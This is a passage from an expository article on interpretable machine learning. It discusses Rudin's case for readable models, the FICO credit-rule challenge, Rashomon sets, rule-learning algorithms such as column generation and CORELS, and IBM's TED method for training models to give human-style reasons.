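Anchors have a smaller following. The index Scinapse lists 1,178 citations for the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, but as of April 2024 the software directory Ecosyste.ms showed no change to the original code since July 2022. Alibi, an open-source toolkit, offers the method for tables, text and images. Citations and downloads reflect interest among researchers and developers, and are a poor guide to how many banks or hospitals show any of these explanations to the people they make decisions about.

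## Using rules that people can read as the model itself

A lender wouldn't need LIME, SHAP or anchors if it decided with a rule short enough to show the applicant. Researchers at IBM found such a rule for the home-equity credit data, and Hind and colleagues print it. It predicts "Good" for anyone who meets all three conditions in either line:

- at least 23 satisfactory trades, a risk estimate of at least 70, and a revolving burden of at most 63
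- at most 22 satisfactory trades, a risk estimate of at least 76, and a revolving burden of at most 78

A trade is a credit account. The revolving burden is what someone owes on credit cards and similar accounts, as a percentage of the credit limit.

Suppose an applicant has 25 satisfactory trades, a risk estimate of 68 and a revolving burden of 60. The second line doesn't apply, because the applicant has too many trades. The applicant meets two of the conditions in the first line but is refused because the risk estimate is two points too low. With a risk estimate of 70 and no other change, the prediction would be "Good", and the applicant can check this without a computer.

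The rule is easy to read, but it classifies only 72% of applications correctly. The case for using it depends partly on whether an unreadable model would be much more accurate.

### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

If a simpler explanation matched a neural network on every application, the bank could use it in place of the network. So if the bank needs the network, any simpler explanation must disagree with it on some applications. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time. A tenth of the people who receive it get a wrong explanation, and they can't tell that theirs is wrong.

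Matching the predictions isn't enough either. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, of depending on race. Its evidence was a linear model of COMPAS's scores that included race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that uses only the other two. (A model can treat racial groups unequally without using race, so this reply doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.)

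The argument is strongest against surrogates that stand in for the whole model. It is weaker against an anchor, which covers only cases of a certain kind, or a Shapley value, which is an average of differences between the model's own outputs. Both can be true and still leave a lot out. Rudin would call them "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, which seems fair, but makes part of the dispute about terminology.

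They can leave out information that matters, though. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that a network relies on. One map shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", but the two maps look almost the same.

Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see that this factor was missing and allow for it themselves. And when a second model is used to explain a black box, its builders have two models to debug if something goes wrong.

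### The credit data and the FICO challenge

These objections would carry less weight if readable models were much less accurate. On the credit data they aren't. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report these results:

| Model | Accuracy on held-out cases |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
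| Boosted trees (each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

A team at Duke University built the two-layer additive model, which is readable. Accuracy varied by around two percentage points between test samples, so the order in the table means little. A decision tree with only seven leaves also reached about 72%, and a model that adds up points for 11 features reached 72.3%. An ordinary computer program found each of them in under ten seconds.

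With that much variation, the data can't rule out a loss of one percentage point, which might matter to a large bank. Rudin answers with the example of a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. The algorithms differed by at most 1%. By reading the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did. A bank with cleaner records would probably gain less.

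The credit data come from FICO, the US credit-scoring company, which released them for a competition in 2018. Rudin recalls that the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. FICO describes the task more neutrally, as creating models with both high accuracy and explainability. A readable model won, which Hind and colleagues identify as the two-line rule. The winning team, Sanjeeb Dash, Oktay Günlük and Dennis Wei, represented IBM Research, according to DQINDIA's *FICO Announces Winners of Inaugural xML Challenge*. A New York University team that included two undergraduates came second, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. Duke's additive model won a separate award, the FICO Recognition Prize.

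The judges scored each explanation on how long it took to read and how useful it was to a data scientist who knew the field but couldn't see the prediction. IBM's victory is therefore evidence that experts can use the rule quickly, but the judges didn't test it on loan applicants.

### Why a readable model might exist at all

Rudin attributes these near-ties to the size of the Rashomon set, the many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect after a Japanese film in which people give conflicting accounts of a murder. If L(f) is a model's error on the training data and f* is the best model of some broad type, the set contains every model *f* of that type for which

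$$L(f)\le L(f^*)+\theta$$

where θ is the extra error that the analyst will tolerate. If this set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes a model that people can read.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) prove a version of this under stated assumptions in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. All possible models can be pictured as points on a map, with models that predict alike close together. They assume that every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ. If we draw as many separate circles of radius δ as will fit inside the Rashomon set, each circle contains a simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as circles. A larger set has room for more circles, which raises this minimum.

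The argument depends mostly on the assumption, which Rudin, Zhong and colleagues defend by noting that a single decision tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees. But that single tree is deeper, and a very deep tree is no easier to read than the boosted trees it replaces. They often find that a tree about five levels deep is accurate enough on the datasets they tried, but this doesn't follow from the proof. "Simple" in the proof can also mean something like a polynomial of lower degree, which wouldn't help most loan applicants.

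The size of the set depends on noise, meaning outcomes that the features don't fully determine. Two people with identical credit files may have different outcomes because one loses a job. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes how noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases. In this account, analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler models, many of which turn out to be about equally good.

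Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), disagreed in a published comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. On one of the company's datasets, a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called the company's algorithm an exception, but Rudin thinks it was typical.

A large Rashomon set is a drawback for an applicant whose loan depends on which model the lender picks. The rule in IBM's tutorial, learned from the same credit data, predicts "Bad" for anyone with more than 17 satisfactory accounts and a risk estimate of 72 or below. An applicant with 25 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 71 and a revolving burden of 60 fails this rule but passes the one that won the competition. Both rules are readable, and each would be a perfectly faithful explanation of its own decision,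 but neither gives the applicant a reason why the lender should use one and not the other.

Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage, since experts can choose the model that best fits what they know. They can now see the options, because a program called TreeFARMS finds all the near-best small trees for a dataset. In one example, it found 1,365 trees for predicting re-arrest. A lender could search such a collection for the fairest tree or the most profitable one, and an applicant who saw only the final rule wouldn't know which the lender had looked for.

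### How a program learns an OR of ANDs

IBM's algorithm comes from *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018). It learns rules made of clauses. Each clause joins conditions with AND, and the rule joins the clauses with OR, so the prediction is positive if at least one clause is satisfied.

Every condition has to be a yes-or-no question, so the program first turns numbers into comparisons, such as whether the risk estimate is at least 70. A hundred such questions can form more than 10³⁰ different clauses. The program must choose the few that make the fewest errors without exceeding a limit on the rule's length.

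Let P be the training cases that the rule should catch and Z the cases it should leave alone. For each possible clause *k*, w is 1 if the rule includes it and 0 if not. For each case *i* in P, ξ is 1 if no chosen clause catches it. K with the subscript *i* stands for the clauses that case *i* satisfies. The program then minimises

$$\sum_{i\in P}\xi_i+\sum_{i\in Z}\sum_{k\in K_i}w_k$$

subject to

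$$\xi_i+\sum_{k\in K_i}w_k\ge 1\ \text{ for each } i\in P,\qquad \sum_k c_k w_k\le C,\qquad w_k\in\{0,1\}$$

The first sum counts the cases the rule misses. The second counts each case it wrongly catches, once for every clause that catches it. The cost *c* of a clause is one plus its number of conditions, and C is the complexity budget. The winning credit rule has two clauses with three conditions each, so it needs a budget of 8.

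No computer could list 10³⁰ clauses, so the algorithm begins with few or none and generates others as it needs them. This is column generation, and it repeats a short loop:

1. Solve the problem with only the clauses found so far, and allow fractions, such as half of a clause, to make it easier.
2. Take two kinds of prices from the solution. The price μ of a case in P is how much the total error would fall if the rule no longer had to catch that case. The price λ is how much the error would fall with one more unit of budget.
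3. Search for the new clause with the lowest *reduced cost*, which is the number of cases in Z that it catches, minus the prices of the cases in P that it catches, plus λ times its complexity.
4. Add the clause if its reduced cost is negative, and start again. Stop when no such clause exists.

Step 3, the pricing step, is a smaller integer program that chooses which conditions to put in one clause. At the end, the algorithm returns to using only whole clauses and picks the best combination from those it has collected.

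A made-up dataset shows why the prices help. Ten borrowers paid late and ten paid on time, and the rule should catch the late payers. The budget is generous, so λ is 0. At first the rule has no clauses, so it misses all ten late payers, and each of them has a price of 1. The pricing step finds the clause "missed payments", which catches six late payers and two on-time payers. Its reduced cost is 2 − 6 = −4, so the algorithm adds it. The total error falls from 10 to 6, because the rule now misses four late payers and wrongly catches two on-time payers.

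In the next round, the four missed borrowers still have a price of 1 each, but the six caught borrowers have a combined price of 2, because catching them adds two errors. A clause that catches five of those six and two reliable payers would have had a reduced cost of −3 in the first round. Now it can't be below zero, so the algorithm doesn't add the clause. The clause "short history and heavy debts" catches three of the four missed borrowers and one reliable payer. Its reduced cost is 1 − 3 = −2, so the algorithm adds it, and the error falls to 4.

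A tighter budget makes long clauses less attractive. If λ were 0.5, the last clause's complexity of 3 would add 1.5 to its reduced cost, raising it to −0.5.

For small datasets, the method can sometimes prove that it has found the best rule for the training data. It can't always do so, because it first solves a version of the problem that allows fractions of clauses, and the clauses in that solution may not work well when each must be used whole or left out. For larger datasets, Dash and colleagues set time limits, run the pricing step on random samples of cases and conditions, and fall back on a quick search through clauses of up to five conditions. With these shortcuts, they can't prove that the rule is the best.

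They tested the rules against random forests on 15 public datasets, which didn't include FICO's. The forests were more accurate on ten and the rules on five. The rules trailed by at most 3.6 percentage points, on two small datasets. This fits a modest version of Rudin's claim, that readable rules are often less accurate but usually only slightly. A later paper, *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021), adapts the same loop to learn rules that are also fair.

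### Rule lists, small trees and weighted rules

Other algorithms make the same trade between errors and length. Rudin writes it as

$$\min_f\ \frac{\text{number of errors}}{n}+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

where *n* is the number of training cases. If λ is 0.01, the model can grow by one rule only if that rule removes errors on at least 1% of them. (This λ is a setting that the analyst chooses, unlike the price in column generation.)

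CORELS solves this problem for rule lists, in which the program checks rules in order and stops at the first that applies. On records from Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts re-arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no re-arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. In under a minute, CORELS found the list and proved that no better one existed, because it uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out huge numbers of lists without checking them. A judge can see that the list treats young men differently from young women, and can object to it.

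GOSDT does the same for decision trees, measuring size by the number of leaves. It produced the seven-leaf credit tree in 8.1 seconds. Older programs such as CART (1984) choose one split at a time by rules of thumb, so they can miss a tree that is both smaller and more accurate.

Generalised linear rule models keep the clauses but give each one a weight, then add up the weights of the clauses that a case satisfies. The 36-term model in IBM's credit tutorial is an example. The weights let many weak signs of risk build up, but the applicant has to add up weights to see why the lender refused. Dash and colleagues don't consider weighted combinations of rules as readable as plain rule sets.

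### Recent comparisons with boosted trees and foundation models

Readable models now compete with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that take a whole table of past cases as input and predict outcomes for new ones without further training. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used health surveys from 442,067 Americans to compare two of these models with eight others on how well they identified people who had had a heart attack.

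The readable model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, then adds up the results. Each model's score was the chance that it ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who hasn't. The readable model scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for the best boosted trees and 0.8440 for TabICL, the better of the two foundation models. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes.

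The choice of features affected scores far more than the choice of model. Many published models for this task use an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which usually follow from the disease. Removing these two features lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly ten times the gap between the best and worst of the ten models.

Readability also let the researchers make the model fairer to women, though its benefit here is less clear. With a single cut-off, the model identified 89.0% of the men who had had heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women. Editing its curves and adjusting the scores for each sex reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. Separate cut-offs for men and women, which are possible with any model, worked about as well. But readability also let the researchers see how sex affected the score, which was partly through its combinations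 with age, general health and smoking.

Heart attacks are a noisy outcome, so this is the kind of problem where Rudin would expect a tie. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) report evidence on the other side in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and kept those whose squared error was within a generous 15% of the best. All 16 models they kept were boosted trees. In a second test, on wine quality, the 27 models they kept were all boosted trees or forests. None of the linear models came within the margin in either test.

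Rudin's 2025 paper answers results like these by arguing that linear models and CART trees are too weak a test, since a straight line can't describe a risk that falls with age and then levels off. Spieker and colleagues didn't try explainable boosting machines or optimised trees, so a readable model might still have qualified. That is untested, though, and these results count against the idea that the simplest models are nearly always good enough.

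*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and programs that search for a formula did best at predicting quantities. Methods that aim for very short models took much longer to train. A developer who finds one quick readable method inaccurate has learned little about the others.

Whether a readable model can match a black box's accuracy depends on the data, so Rudin's proposals for regulation seem easier to defend than a general claim that readable models lose no accuracy. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, which would at least show how much accuracy the black box adds.

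### Text and images

For text and images, Rudin accepts that complex networks are far ahead. The 2025 paper attributes this to the lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so there is a right answer, and extra complexity helps to find it. But some image problems, like many tabular ones, are very noisy, such as predicting from a scan who will fall ill within five years.

For images, Rudin hopes for a network that classifies them by comparison. During training, the network selects parts of training pictures as prototypes, such as the head or throat feathers of a particular sparrow. It then classifies a new bird by how closely its parts resemble the prototypes, so the comparisons are the computation that produces the classification. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that such networks are as accurate as unrestricted ones.

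Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, take a similar approach to tables. They replace the last layer of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and users can see the weights. A loan officer, for example, could see which earlier borrowers counted most. Accuracy on 55 datasets was about the same as that of existing foundation models.

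Both designs explain more than a saliency map but much less than the credit rule. A neural network still determines what counts as similar, so the reader learns that one throat resembles another, or that applicant 1272 resembles five earlier borrowers, but not what makes them alike.

### Long rules and opaque features

Rules can become too long to read. Dash and colleagues tested an algorithm that learned rules with about 124 clauses and conditions in total from one set of chemical-sensor data. Rudin replies that a long model can still give short explanations. If each clause is a ground for refusing a loan, the lender only has to show the applicant one clause that applied, even if the model has hundreds of others.

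This works only when the clauses describe who is refused. In the winning credit rule they describe who is approved, so a refused applicant has failed every clause, and a full explanation has to cover them all. That is easy here because there are only two clauses, and only one can apply to any applicant, but it would be impractical with a hundred. A lender can avoid the problem by learning clauses that predict "Bad", as IBM's tutorial does, but a regulator who wants to check the whole model would still have to read every clause.

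A short rule can also contain a feature that nobody can interpret, and Hind and colleagues object that readable models are inadequate in that case. The risk estimate in the credit rule is a partial example, because it combines other signs of risk into one number and the data don't include the formula. The applicant with a score of 68 learns that another score was too low, and may reasonably ask why.

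Rudin limits the argument to data with naturally meaningful features, so this objection partly falls outside it. The Rashomon set also helps answer the objection, because equally accurate models can depend on different features. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues scrambled the risk estimates in the credit data and measured how much each model's error increased. The error of the boosted trees rose by 18%, but that of Duke's additive model rose by only 1%. A lender could choose Duke's model and largely avoid relying on the unexplained risk estimates, although the other features may carry much of the same information.

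Additive models have a further problem. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, points out that different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. For instance, if two features always rise and fall together, points can move from one to the other without changing anyone's score. If one of these features appears to matter more, that may be an accident of training.

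### Rules that predict without giving a cause

The credit rule has some odd consequences. Someone with 22 satisfactory trades, a risk estimate of 72 and a revolving burden of 60 fails it. With one more satisfactory trade, the first line applies, a risk estimate of 70 is enough, and the prediction becomes "Good". Someone with 22 trades, a risk estimate of 80 and a burden of 70 passes the rule, but would fail it with one more trade because the first line allows a burden of only 63. It's hard to believe that one more account in good standing makes the first person safer and the second riskier.

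Rudin, Zhong and colleagues would probably count this in favour of readable models, whose flaws people can at least understand. Anyone can find this flaw by working through the model by hand. Their remedy is to search the Rashomon set for a model in which having more satisfactory accounts never counts against an applicant.

That would remove the oddity but wouldn't make the rule causal. Rudin's 2025 paper accepts that many good models have no causal meaning. Courts predict future crimes from past ones, for example, although the past crimes don't cause the future ones. This is hard to reconcile with Rudin's earlier argument that people who try to game a published rule do no harm, because a well-designed score rewards real improvement. That argument holds only if the things people change to raise their scores also make them more likely to repay.

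To find out whether they do, Rudin recommends a separate study that doesn't rely on any single model. An analyst would match borrowers who are almost identical except for, say, their card balances, and compare how many in each group fell behind on their payments.

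## Teaching a model people's reasons along with its decisions

A rule that requires a risk estimate of at least 70 is exact, but many applicants don't know what a risk estimate is. A loan officer is more likely to tell them that their salary is too low or that they already owe too much. Hind and colleagues propose teaching a model such reasons along with its decisions, as a supervisor teaches a new officer. Their method, Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED), trains the model on decisions paired with reasons. The reasons the model learns to give are called taught explanations.

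The method is most useful when the features mean nothing to the person who gets the explanation. The reasons don't have to mention the features. A loan officer can write "loan information is not trustworthy", which no single box on the form records. Someone also has to list every possible reason before training, so a regulator could ask the lender for all its grounds for refusing loans. Hind and colleagues hope that writing reasons down will also expose bias, because biased decisions are harder to justify. That seems optimistic, since a biased officer can write down a respectable reason.

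### Merging decisions and reasons into one class

Ordinary training data pair the features of each case, X, with a label, Y. TED adds a reason, E, so each case becomes a triple (X, Y, E). The reason can be a phrase, a picture or a recording, as long as each distinct reason has its own number. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, write the goal as

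$$p(y,e\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid y,x)$$

The first factor is the probability of each decision for a given case, which an ordinary classifier estimates. The second is the probability of each reason, given the case and the decision.

The simplest version of TED merges each decision and its reason into a single class. Hind and colleagues illustrate this with eight cancer patients:

| Patients | Treatment | Reason | Merged class |
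|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3 and 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
| 5 and 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

Adding reasons increases the number of classes the classifier learns from three to five, but its algorithm doesn't have to change. For a ninth patient, it might output B3, which a short decoding step splits back into treatment B and reason 3.

A model trained this way can't recommend treatment C for reason 1, because no expert gave that pair. It also can't produce a new reason, even when none of the five reasons fits the patient. Merging also leaves fewer examples per class, and here two classes have only one patient each.

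It can even change the decision. Suppose the classifier gives the ninth patient a 30% chance of belonging to A1, 30% to A2 and 40% to B3. B3 is the most likely class, so the output is treatment B, although treatment A has a total of 60%. A developer can avoid this by adding up the probabilities for each treatment, choosing the treatment with the highest total, and then picking the most likely reason for it.

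### The tic-tac-toe and loan experiments

Hind and colleagues first tested TED on tic-tac-toe. They labeled each of the 4,520 legal positions in which the game isn't over with a preferred move and a reason, using the first of four rules that applied: win, block the opponent from winning, threaten a win, or take an empty square. Combining the nine squares with the four reasons gives 36 merged classes.

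A small neural network trained only on moves chose the preferred move in 96.5% of the held-out positions. When also trained on reasons, it chose the preferred move in 97.4% and gave the correct reason in 96.3%. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018), a longer account of the method, shows that the 96.3% counts only positions where both the move and the reason are right. The held-out tenth of the data has 452 positions, so the improvement in moves is about four positions.

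The FICO credit data used in the second test contain no reasons, so they generated some from the two-line rule that won FICO's competition. Two reasons cover approvals, one for each line. Six cover refusals, depending on which line applied and whether the applicant missed that line's limit on the risk estimate, the revolving burden or both. A random forest trained without reasons predicted the correct decision for 99.2% of applicants. When trained with reasons, it predicted the correct decision for 99.6% and the correct reason for 99.4%.

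Other models of this data reach only about 72%. The forest scored higher because Hind and colleagues changed every repayment label that disagreed with the rule, more than a quarter of all the labels. The forest was therefore relearning the rule rather than predicting who would repay, and applying the rule directly would have scored 100% on both decisions and reasons.

Hind and colleagues acknowledge that these accuracies may be artificially high. They conclude that a model can learn reasons very accurately when the reasons follow simple logic, and that its decisions don't get worse. The results support this conclusion, but they don't show how TED would perform on real human reasons, because rules produced every reason in both tests.

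The small gains in accuracy may have come about because "bad" covers applicants who failed in six different ways, and each way may be easier for a program to learn than the mixture.

### Shared networks and similar cases

Merging works only when the reasons come from a fixed list. Codella and colleagues tried two other versions, which can also handle reasons that are numbers, such as ratings.

The multi-task version is a neural network with two outputs, one for the decision and one for the reason. The two share the network's earlier layers, and training minimises

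$$\text{loss}_Y+\lambda\,\text{loss}_E$$

where λ sets how much errors in the reasons count.

The other version uses embeddings. A network turns each case into a list of 64 numbers, and the program finds the past cases whose lists are most similar to that of the new case. It then averages their decisions and reasons, giving closer cases more weight. Training arranges the lists so that cases with similar labels or reasons end up close together. For two cases *a* and *b* with lists f_a and f_b, the loss is

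$$L(a,b)=\begin{cases}1-\cos(f_a,f_b) & \text{if the cases should be close}\\ \max\bigl(\cos(f_a,f_b)-m,\,0\bigr) & \text{if they should be far apart}\end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Pairs that should be far apart add nothing to the loss once their cosine falls to the margin *m*. The program can calculate this loss from labels, reasons, or a weighted sum of the two.

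Codella and colleagues tested both versions on photographs of skin lesions with three possible diagnoses. In place of reasons, they used 47 groups of pictures, sorted by appearance by one person who wasn't a medical expert. The table gives each method's percentages correct on 600 test images, using its best settings.

| Method | Diagnosis | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on diagnoses only | 70.5 | – |
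| Network trained on groups only | 66.3 | 41.1 |
| Two outputs, best setting for diagnosis | 71.5 | 43.2 |
| Two outputs, best setting for groups | 65.4 | 44.7 |
| Similar cases, embeddings trained on groups | 73.3 | 33.7 |

Every method chose the wrong group more than half the time, and the best method for diagnosis was among the worse ones for finding the group. About 67% of all the images showed harmless moles, so always giving that diagnosis would have been nearly as accurate as using any of the methods. With two outputs, the model diagnosed less accurately at eight of the nine settings of λ than when it was trained on diagnoses alone.

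The second dataset was about smells. The features were about 5,000 chemical measurements of each molecule, the label was how pleasant people found it, and the "reasons" were 19 other ratings, such as "musky" and "burnt", averaged over 49 people. When Codella and colleagues sorted pleasantness into three levels, the embedding version got 65.2% right, compared with 52.2% for the best ordinary model. But there were only 69 test molecules, so the difference was nine molecules. The result also depended on copying from the single most similar molecule, since averaging over the 20 most similar lowered the accuracy to 44.9%. When they measured the error on the original 100-point scale, the ordinary models did better.

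The 2018 paper adds a larger test on 1,000 photographs that people had rated for beauty and for 11 related attributes. Accuracy rose from 41.4% for an ordinary network to 52.6% for embeddings trained on both the labels and the attributes. Embeddings trained on the labels alone reached 51.1%, so most of the gain came from the embeddings themselves.

These ratings came from people, unlike the reasons in the first two tests, but nobody gave them as reasons for a decision. A rating of "musky" describes a smell, and the muskiness may or may not be why someone disliked it.

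### Inconsistent and missing reasons

Officers disagree and make mistakes, and a bank's old files may contain no reasons. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) simulated these problems in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*. They learned a new rule from the credit data and used it to generate decisions and reasons such as "high debt". They left out the risk estimate because it made explanations more opaque. They also used a dataset about employees who might leave a company. One of the researchers, a manager with 17 years' experience, used a rule-learning program to help write rules for spotting these employees.

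To imitate disagreement, the researchers varied the point at which debt counts as high, or occasionally misread a level of debt as the next one up or down. Accuracy fell gradually, and a random forest stayed close to the best score possible with that much noise. To imitate missing reasons, they deleted most of the reasons, trained a model on those that remained to predict the missing ones from the features and decisions, and then applied TED as usual. Accuracy fell only slightly when they kept 10% of the original reasons.

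The choice of classifier mattered more. TED can run with any classifier, but it doesn't work well with all of them. With over 30 possible reasons, the random forest's reasons were still almost perfectly accurate, but the average accuracy of reasons from LightGBM and support vector machines, two other standard methods, sometimes fell to 50%.

The simulated officers all follow the same rule and differ only in where they set a cutoff or how they read a number. Real officers may follow different rules, or may refuse someone on instinct and look for a reason afterwards, and the simulation covers neither case.

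One of the possible reasons in the employee data, "mid-career crisis", also implies more than the features support. A sign of it is that 10 to 15 years have passed since the last promotion. A manager would understand the phrase at once, but the model uses only the number of months since that promotion, and the employee may be content.

TED works better for decisions that people make than for events that happen later. Hind, Wei and Zhang note that it is hard to explain from an application why a borrower defaulted. A model that predicts repayment has no natural source of reasons, because nobody decided that the borrower would fall behind. A bank can instead train TED on its officers' decisions, but the model will then imitate the officers, including their mistakes.

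There appears to be no published test of TED on reasons that experts wrote for their own decisions, though one may exist under another name. In IBM's four papers on the method, the reasons come from rules, sorted pictures and averaged ratings.

### A correct reason from a model that uses postcodes

Even if a model predicted people's reasons perfectly, those reasons might not be faithful to how the model makes its decisions. Imagine a bank whose officers refuse anyone who earns less than £25,000 and record the reason as "insufficient income". In the bank's files, everyone from the north of the city earns less than that and everyone from the south earns more. A model trained on these files could learn to use only the postcode. It would output "refuse, insufficient income" for northern applicants and match the officers' decision and reason every time.

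The fault appears only when income and postcode come apart:

| Applicant | Officers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| North, £20,000 | Refuse: insufficient income | Refuse: insufficient income |
| South, £40,000 | Approve | Approve |
| North, £40,000 | Approve | Refuse: insufficient income |
| South, £20,000 | Refuse: insufficient income | Approve |

The first two kinds of applicant are the only ones in the files, so the model would score 100% on both decisions and reasons in a test on held-out files. The northern applicant on £20,000 gets a reason that is true and matches what an officer would have written. The reason is still unfaithful, because income played no part in the model's decision. If this person got a raise to £40,000 and applied again, the model would refuse again and give the same reason.

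Merging the decision and the reason into one class guarantees that the two are consistent, but not that either depends on income.

Hind and colleagues reply that TED "seeks to replicate the reasoning process of a human domain user", not to reveal how a model works. They think methods that examine the model itself are more suitable for its builders. Codella and colleagues accordingly define an explanation as information that people can use to verify an output. "Insufficient income" fits this definition quite well, because the northern applicant on £40,000 who knows the bank's minimum can show that the refusal was a mistake without knowing anything about the model.

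The reply states the aim accurately but overstates what the training achieves. Training rewards the model for producing the same decisions and reasons as the officers, however it arrives at them. In this example, the model has copied what the officers wrote but not how they decided. An applicant told "we refused you because of insufficient income" will take "because" literally unless the bank explains otherwise.

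Checking the stated reason against the file would catch some of these errors, but it wouldn't catch the southern applicant on £20,000, whom the model approves. It would also be useless for a reason like "loan information is not trustworthy". A better check is to change only the postcode and run the model again. TED allows this because its model is an ordinary classifier, and a bank could also use LIME or SHAP on it.

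The officers themselves could also decide by postcode and write "insufficient income" to hide it. The model would then closely copy how they really decide, but its explanations would repeat their false reason.

TED may still make such shortcuts less likely. If officers sometimes refuse northerners for low income and sometimes for heavy debts, a model can't use the postcode to tell which reason applies, so it has to use other information to predict the reason correctly.

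### e-SNLI and reasons in people's own words

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) provide some evidence for this in *e-SNLI*. They started from SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs for which a model has to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers paid crowd workers to explain each answer. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in one sentence and walks away empty-handed in the other. The worker's reason for "contradiction" is that holding a stick means using one's hands.

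In the SNLI dataset, second sentences that contain words such as "nobody" or "sleeping" are mostly contradictions, so a model can guess many answers without reading the first sentence. Camburu and colleagues trained networks that were given only the second sentence. On the first 100 test pairs, these networks got 66 answers right but produced only about 7 correct reasons. A network given both sentences got 80 answers right and produced about 28 correct reasons. The shortcut was therefore much less useful for producing correct reasons than for producing correct answers.

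This is a good argument for asking a model for reasons as well as answers. It probably applies less to TED, because a model is much more likely to pick the right reason from a list of eight by chance than to write a correct one by chance.

Camburu and colleagues had workers redo the 11% of reasons that followed an empty template, such as "just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". In a sample of 1,000, the remaining error rate was 9.6% overall and 19.6% where one sentence implied the other. The workers also saw the correct answer before writing, so they were justifying somebody else's decision.

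Learning to write reasons didn't affect the accuracy of the network's answers, which was 84.0% either way. But when the network chose an answer before writing a reason, only 34.7% of its reasons for correct answers were correct. Camburu and colleagues then reversed the order, so that one network wrote a reason and a second chose the answer from that reason alone. The best version wrote correct reasons 64.3% of the time, but the accuracy of its answers fell to 81.7%.

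Explanations are arguably more faithful in the reversed order, because the answer depends on the written reason. But the second network may rely on the reason's phrasing instead of its meaning. Many reasons contain "implies" or "does not imply", which almost reveals the answer. The first network may also have used a shortcut to choose its words.

Current language models write far better than these networks from 2018, so the low scores don't show what is possible now. The difficulty of grading free text has changed less. Camburu and colleagues tried BLEU, an automatic score that counts shared strings of words. The network's reasons scored 22.4 and the workers' own reasons scored 22.5, although about two-thirds of the network's reasons were wrong. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that researchers who use e-SNLI therefore compare 50 to 100 reasons by hand. TED's fixed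 lists avoid this problem but convey less information.

### Using reasons to change what a model relies on

An older line of research uses people's reasons to improve the model and doesn't output them at all. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked people to highlight the phrases that made a film review positive or negative. They called these phrases rationales. For each one, they made a copy of the review without the phrase, and trained the model to be less sure about the copy than about the original. For a positive review *x* and its copy *v*, a model with weights *w* should satisfy

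$$w\cdot x-w\cdot v\ge\mu$$

where μ is the minimum drop in the score. Training can break this condition, but pays a penalty for doing so.

With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Rationales for only half of the reviews raised it to 91.7%.

TED doesn't include a condition like this, but one would help with the postcode model. If officers marked the income on each refused application, training could require the model to be less confident in a refusal when the income is hidden. A model that used only postcodes would always fail this condition. The condition wouldn't stop a model from using the postcode as well as the income, but it would push the model to use the fact that the officers cited.

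### The time reasons take and how much people agree

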